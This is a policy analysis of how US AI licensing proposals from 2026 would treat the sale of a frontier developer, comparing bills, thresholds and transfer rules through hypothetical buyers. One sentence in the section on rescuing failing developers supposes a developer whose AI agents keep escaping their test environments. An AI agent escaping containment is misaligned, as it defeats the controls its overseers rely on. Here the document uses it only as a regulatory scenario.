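No US law would require Orrin to submit its purchase of Hazel to that kind of review. In 2026, however, federal officials began deciding when some developers could release their most capable models, although no licensing law gave them that power. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would create a regular system for these decisions. Someone will eventually want to buy a company that holds a federal approval, and the law will need a rule for what happens to that approval.

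### How officials cleared models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both.

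On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and had told officials who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

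The export controls covered two models from one developer, and the green light let OpenAI launch one model. Officials did not judge a whole company or named managers in either case. If Orrin had bought the weights of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, it could not have learned from any public document whether the green light still applied. Officials had dealt with OpenAI about its own launch, and Orrin might have wanted weaker safeguards or different customers. Orrin would probably have asked officials, if only because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

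It is easier to predict what happens to an export licence when a company changes hands. US export rules generally forbid the holder to transfer the licence without the Commerce Department's prior written approval, but this rule would not apply if a buyer purchased the holder's shares.

### The three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and in how much a developer needs permission for.

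Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would apply mainly to the product. After Orrin bought Tamarack, the next model would need its own approval, and officials would see how Orrin's managers had tested it. Officials would have no such opportunity with models that Tamarack had already released.

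The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. This could help after a takeover, because an evaluator working beside Tamarack's safety team would notice if Orrin dissolved it. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

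The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities, or the resources it puts into development, may grow. Such a limit would need its own rule for mergers. Suppose Orrin and Tamarack each train models with 100 units of computing power and may each increase this by 50% a year. On the day Orrin buys Tamarack, it controls 200 units. If officials count the purchase as growth, Orrin has broken its limit without building anything. If they ignore it, the combined company can put all 200 units into one model, although neither company alone could have used more than 150 that year.

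Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations, which the government licenses to audit AI developers.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor and not a ceiling. Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues discusses what would happen when a developer changes hands. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, is a better guide to how Congress might handle a sale, because it has rules on owners, affiliates and successors.

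### What the July FRONTIER Act would do in a sale

Trahan introduced the original bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Much of it follows New York's law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with almost the same list of owners as New York's. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, or no later than the day a model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. New York's law does not set a specific day for updates after such changes. The penalty would be $10,000 for each day without a current statement, ten times New York's, but officials still could not refuse a buyer.

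Like New York's law, the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so neither covers a company that only buys a finished one.

The July bill would have made this gap harder for states to close. It would have barred them from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind it targeted. For this ban, the bill defined a developer to include anyone who "owns" a model and is not solely its deployer. Orrin could therefore have counted as a developer under the ban on state rules but not under the federal duties. If New York had restored its old clause making the recipient of a model responsible for it, Orrin could have challenged the clause in court. The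 revised bill would remove most of this problem by keeping state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

**Affiliates and thresholds.** The July bill has two upper tiers, large and very large, and officials would determine each developer's tier on the first day of each month. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have had revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The table shows how the test would apply to Alder, the small developer from the New York example, under three owners.

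| Owner of Alder | Combined revenue, 36 months | Combined AI spending, 36 months | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its founders | $130m | $700m | No |
| A fund whose ten other companies do no AI work | $1,630m | $700m | No |
| Orrin, which has spent $400m on AI | $10,130m | $1,100m | Yes |

The fund makes Alder a large developer in New York because the state's test counts only revenue. The federal test fits its purpose better, since ten companies that do no AI work do little to make Alder's models more dangerous. But it might miss a wealthy buyer that has never spent money on AI and is about to start.

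Read literally, the definition of an affiliate omits direct control, a flaw that matters in almost every share purchase. It covers an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another entity "through an intermediary". Orrin would therefore be Alder's affiliate if it held the shares through a subsidiary, but not if it held them directly. This is probably a drafting error, and a court might correct it. Until one does, a buyer could try to keep Alder below the threshold by buying the shares in its own name.

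A developer that becomes large after the bill's first year would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. If Orrin bought Alder on 15 March 2028, the monthly test would first count Orrin's spending on 1 April, and Alder would have until 30 June. (Alder could raise the same objection as in New York, that Orrin was not yet its affiliate when Orrin spent the money.) Some delay is reasonable, because a serious framework takes time to write. But Orrin's managers would be changing the company during those months, while Alder would owe little more than transparency reports on new models and reports of serious incidents. Tamarack would not get the 90 days after a sale, because it would have become a large developer long before.

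**Emergency orders.** The Commerce Secretary could issue an order suspending the use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer's "successors and assigns" and, unless it provided otherwise, would cover later versions of the model. If Tamarack received an order on 1 March and sold the weights to Orrin on 10 March, Orrin could not run the model either. The ordinary safety duties, however, would not transfer to a new owner with the model.

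The restriction might not last. A first order lasts at most 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal requires a new finding about a frontier developer's use of the model, but by then Tamarack would have stopped using it, and Orrin would not be a frontier developer. Officials would have to argue that Tamarack was still involved or find another legal power to use against Orrin.

A takeover could end only one approval in the bill, the auditor's licence. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to assess them at least every six months. The government would have to revoke the auditor's licence if a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry. The firm that assesses Tamarack would almost certainly lose its licence if Orrin bought it, but Tamarack would keep all its approvals under the bill if Orrin bought Tamarack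 itself.

The firm could lose its licence in that case too if it earned much of its income from consulting for Orrin, because Orrin would now be part of the AI industry. The bill would require auditors to report where their money comes from, so officials should be able to see the problem. They might be reluctant to act on it if few other auditors had a licence.

The assessments could also lead officials to review a company again after a takeover. If new information convinced the auditor that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to report this. For example, if the auditor had relied on Tamarack's team of twelve and concluded on 3 July that the remaining staff could not do the work, its report would be due by 10 July. Tamarack would then have 21 days from receiving the report to respond to the government. Officials could also order an extra assessment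 when the risk had changed significantly. Both rules would apply only to very large developers, so they would cover Tamarack only if its revenue and AI spending, including its affiliates', were high enough.

### Other proposals for licences and reviews

Several narrower proposals would treat a sale differently. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review a model before its first release and again before the release of any substantially modified version. The review would last 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. A change of owner is neither a first release nor a modification, so Orrin could take over a reviewed model and keep selling it unchanged without another review.

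The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, an operator that offers a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. If Tamarack earned $900 million from a model in 2027, then sold the model to Orrin in January 2028, Orrin would have earned nothing from it in 2027. Unless the final wording counts the seller's revenue, the department could lose its power over the model for a year.

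Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charters for AI companies, modelled on the oversight of national banks. Her plan is a framework rather than a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Every company would need reapproval after ten years, so if one were sold in the second year of its charter, the next full review could be eight years away. The framework would provide some oversight in the meantime by requiring an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Executives would also have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, so a new owner's managers would have to do so within three months.

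OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, Markus Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* introduces a model bill for advanced AI that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in April 2024.

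These proposals mainly cover how a developer gets an approval. None is built around the sale of a developer, but their designs would affect a sale differently. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 paper, proposes one approval before a large training run and another before deployment. If Orrin bought Tamarack between the two, officials would examine the model again with Orrin in charge. A 2025 Carnegie paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argues for regulating companies instead of individual models, based partly on their research spending. A takeover matters more under that approach because the approval depends on how the company behaves, which the buyer can change without changing a model.

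### The case for letting approvals survive

The most practical argument for letting a licence survive a sale is that it carries duties as well as permission. If Tamarack's licence ended when Orrin bought it, any duty to report incidents or admit inspectors that depended on the licence would end too. Customers might still be running copies of the model on their own computers, and officials would have less power over Tamarack just as new managers arrived. Lawmakers could avoid this by stating in the law that the duties outlast the licence.

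Letting a licence survive a sale also makes it easier to rescue a failing developer. For example, if a developer is running out of money and its agents keep escaping from their test environments, a better-run rival might buy it and fix the containment. If the sale ended the licence, the rival could not lawfully operate the business it had bought, so it might prefer to wait for the bankruptcy auction. A company that wants the model weights but has no interest in the safety work might then outbid it.

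The third argument concerns political power. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. It notes that the administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic while fighting the company in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. The warning is about model releases, but it applies at least as strongly to sales. Buyers and sellers are usually in a hurry, so an official could block a deal by delaying it, without having to give reasons that a court could examine. Fixed grounds for refusal, a deadline and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. The unpublished 2026 framework has no visible protections of this kind.

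### The case for a fresh review

A buyer can change a developer's finances as well as its staff. Tamarack may have been able to delay a model for two months because its founders did not need the revenue. If Orrin borrowed $3 billion at 10% annual interest to buy the company, it would owe $50 million in interest over a two-month delay. The same team using the same procedures would face much more pressure to finish early.

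Another danger is that companies will buy approvals they could not earn. Suppose a licence is worth $500 million to either of two developers and applying for one costs $10 million. The careful developer has a 90% chance of success and the careless one 20%. Either could instead buy a dormant company that already has a licence.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from applying | 0.9 × $500m − $10m = $440m | 0.2 × $500m − $10m = $90m |
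| Gain from a licence that is certain | $500m | $500m |
| Most it would pay for the dormant company | $60m | $410m |

If approvals automatically survive a sale, a careless developer can outbid a careful one for a dormant company that holds them, because they are worth more to a developer that officials would probably have refused a licence. A licence-and-hire deal can create such a company.

The example assumes that officials do nothing after the sale. If they inspected often and could revoke the licence within a month, the dormant company would be worth much less to the careless developer. The danger of letting a licence survive a sale therefore depends heavily on the regulator's staff and powers, and a new federal AI regulator would probably start with few staff and few powers.

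### Four transfer rules applied to one purchase

In this hypothetical example, Congress passes a licensing law in 2027, and Tamarack holds a licence, attached to the company, to release frontier models. On 3 April 2028, Orrin signs a contract to buy all of Tamarack's shares and hopes to close on 1 June. Orrin plans to cut the safety team from twelve people to five on 15 June and to move the next model's release from November to 1 September. None of the five who would remain knows how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator needs 90 days to examine a buyer, and Tamarack's next yearly audit is due on 1 February 2029.

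| Rule | Orrin takes control | Officials finish examining its plans | Models already on sale | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic survival | 1 June | Never, unless the audit or an incident prompts them | Stay on sale | Released on 1 September without the biological test |
| Provisional survival with a deadline | 1 June | 30 August | Stay on sale | Can be released on 1 September if Orrin meets the conditions |
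| Prior consent | 3 July, if it applies on 4 April | 3 July | Stay on sale | Can be released on 1 September if Orrin meets the conditions |
| Automatic lapse | 1 June | 30 August, if it applies on closing day | Withdrawn for 90 days | Can be released on 1 September if Orrin gets a licence |

If the licence automatically survived the sale, the new model would be in use for five months before the auditor looked at the reduced team. It would help if Tamarack's licence required the biological test by name, because Orrin would then break a condition by skipping it. But officials who write a licence cannot foresee everything a later owner might cut.

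Provisional survival would keep the licence in force for existing products while officials examined Orrin. Until 30 August, Orrin could repair security faults but could not release a new model or cut the safety team. The rule would cost little in this example. If each of the seven people Orrin wants to dismiss costs $600,000 a year, keeping them for the extra 76 days would cost about $870,000. Officials could then allow most of the cuts on condition that Orrin keeps someone who can run the biological test, and Orrin could still release the model on 1 September.

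The rule works badly if officials refuse. Orrin would already own Tamarack and would have to sell it again, probably at a loss. By then Orrin might also have copied the weights and studied Tamarack's research, and selling the company could not undo that. An authority could reduce the damage by requiring Tamarack, until the decision, to keep its weights on separate servers that Orrin's staff cannot access.

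Prior consent, the American rule for nuclear plants, avoids this problem because Orrin gets nothing until officials agree. It delays the purchase by 32 days here, and by more if Orrin's application is incomplete. Tamarack's researchers would not know for three months who their employer would be, and some might leave. The delay is most harmful in a rescue. If Tamarack ran out of money on 20 May, consent on 3 July would come 44 days too late. A law based on prior consent would therefore need a faster emergency route, and the obvious one is provisional survival.

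A well-advised buyer can largely turn automatic lapse into prior consent, even though lapse looks like the strictest rule. Orrin would apply on 4 April and postpone the closing until it had its new licence, much as a new British nuclear site licence can start when the old one ends. The rule mostly hurts buyers that cannot wait. If Tamarack earns $40 million a month from its models, withdrawing them for 90 days would cost about $120 million, and every customer would lose the service whether or not Orrin was a suitable owner.

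Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if officials miss their deadline. In that case, British law treats the buyer of a bank as approved, and the American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model. Provisional survival allows a safer default, because the freeze on new models could continue. Existing customers would keep their service, and Orrin could ask a court to order a decision. Delay would then harm Orrin, so the law would need to limit it, or officials could punish a company by never answering.

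Orrin could avoid all four rules with a licence-and-hire deal, because nobody would acquire control of Tamarack. Officials would examine Orrin when it applied for its own licence, but they would have no reason to examine Tamarack until a third company tried to buy what was left of it. This route becomes more attractive the more a law delays ordinary purchases, unless the law also counts taking over a developer's staff as a change of control.
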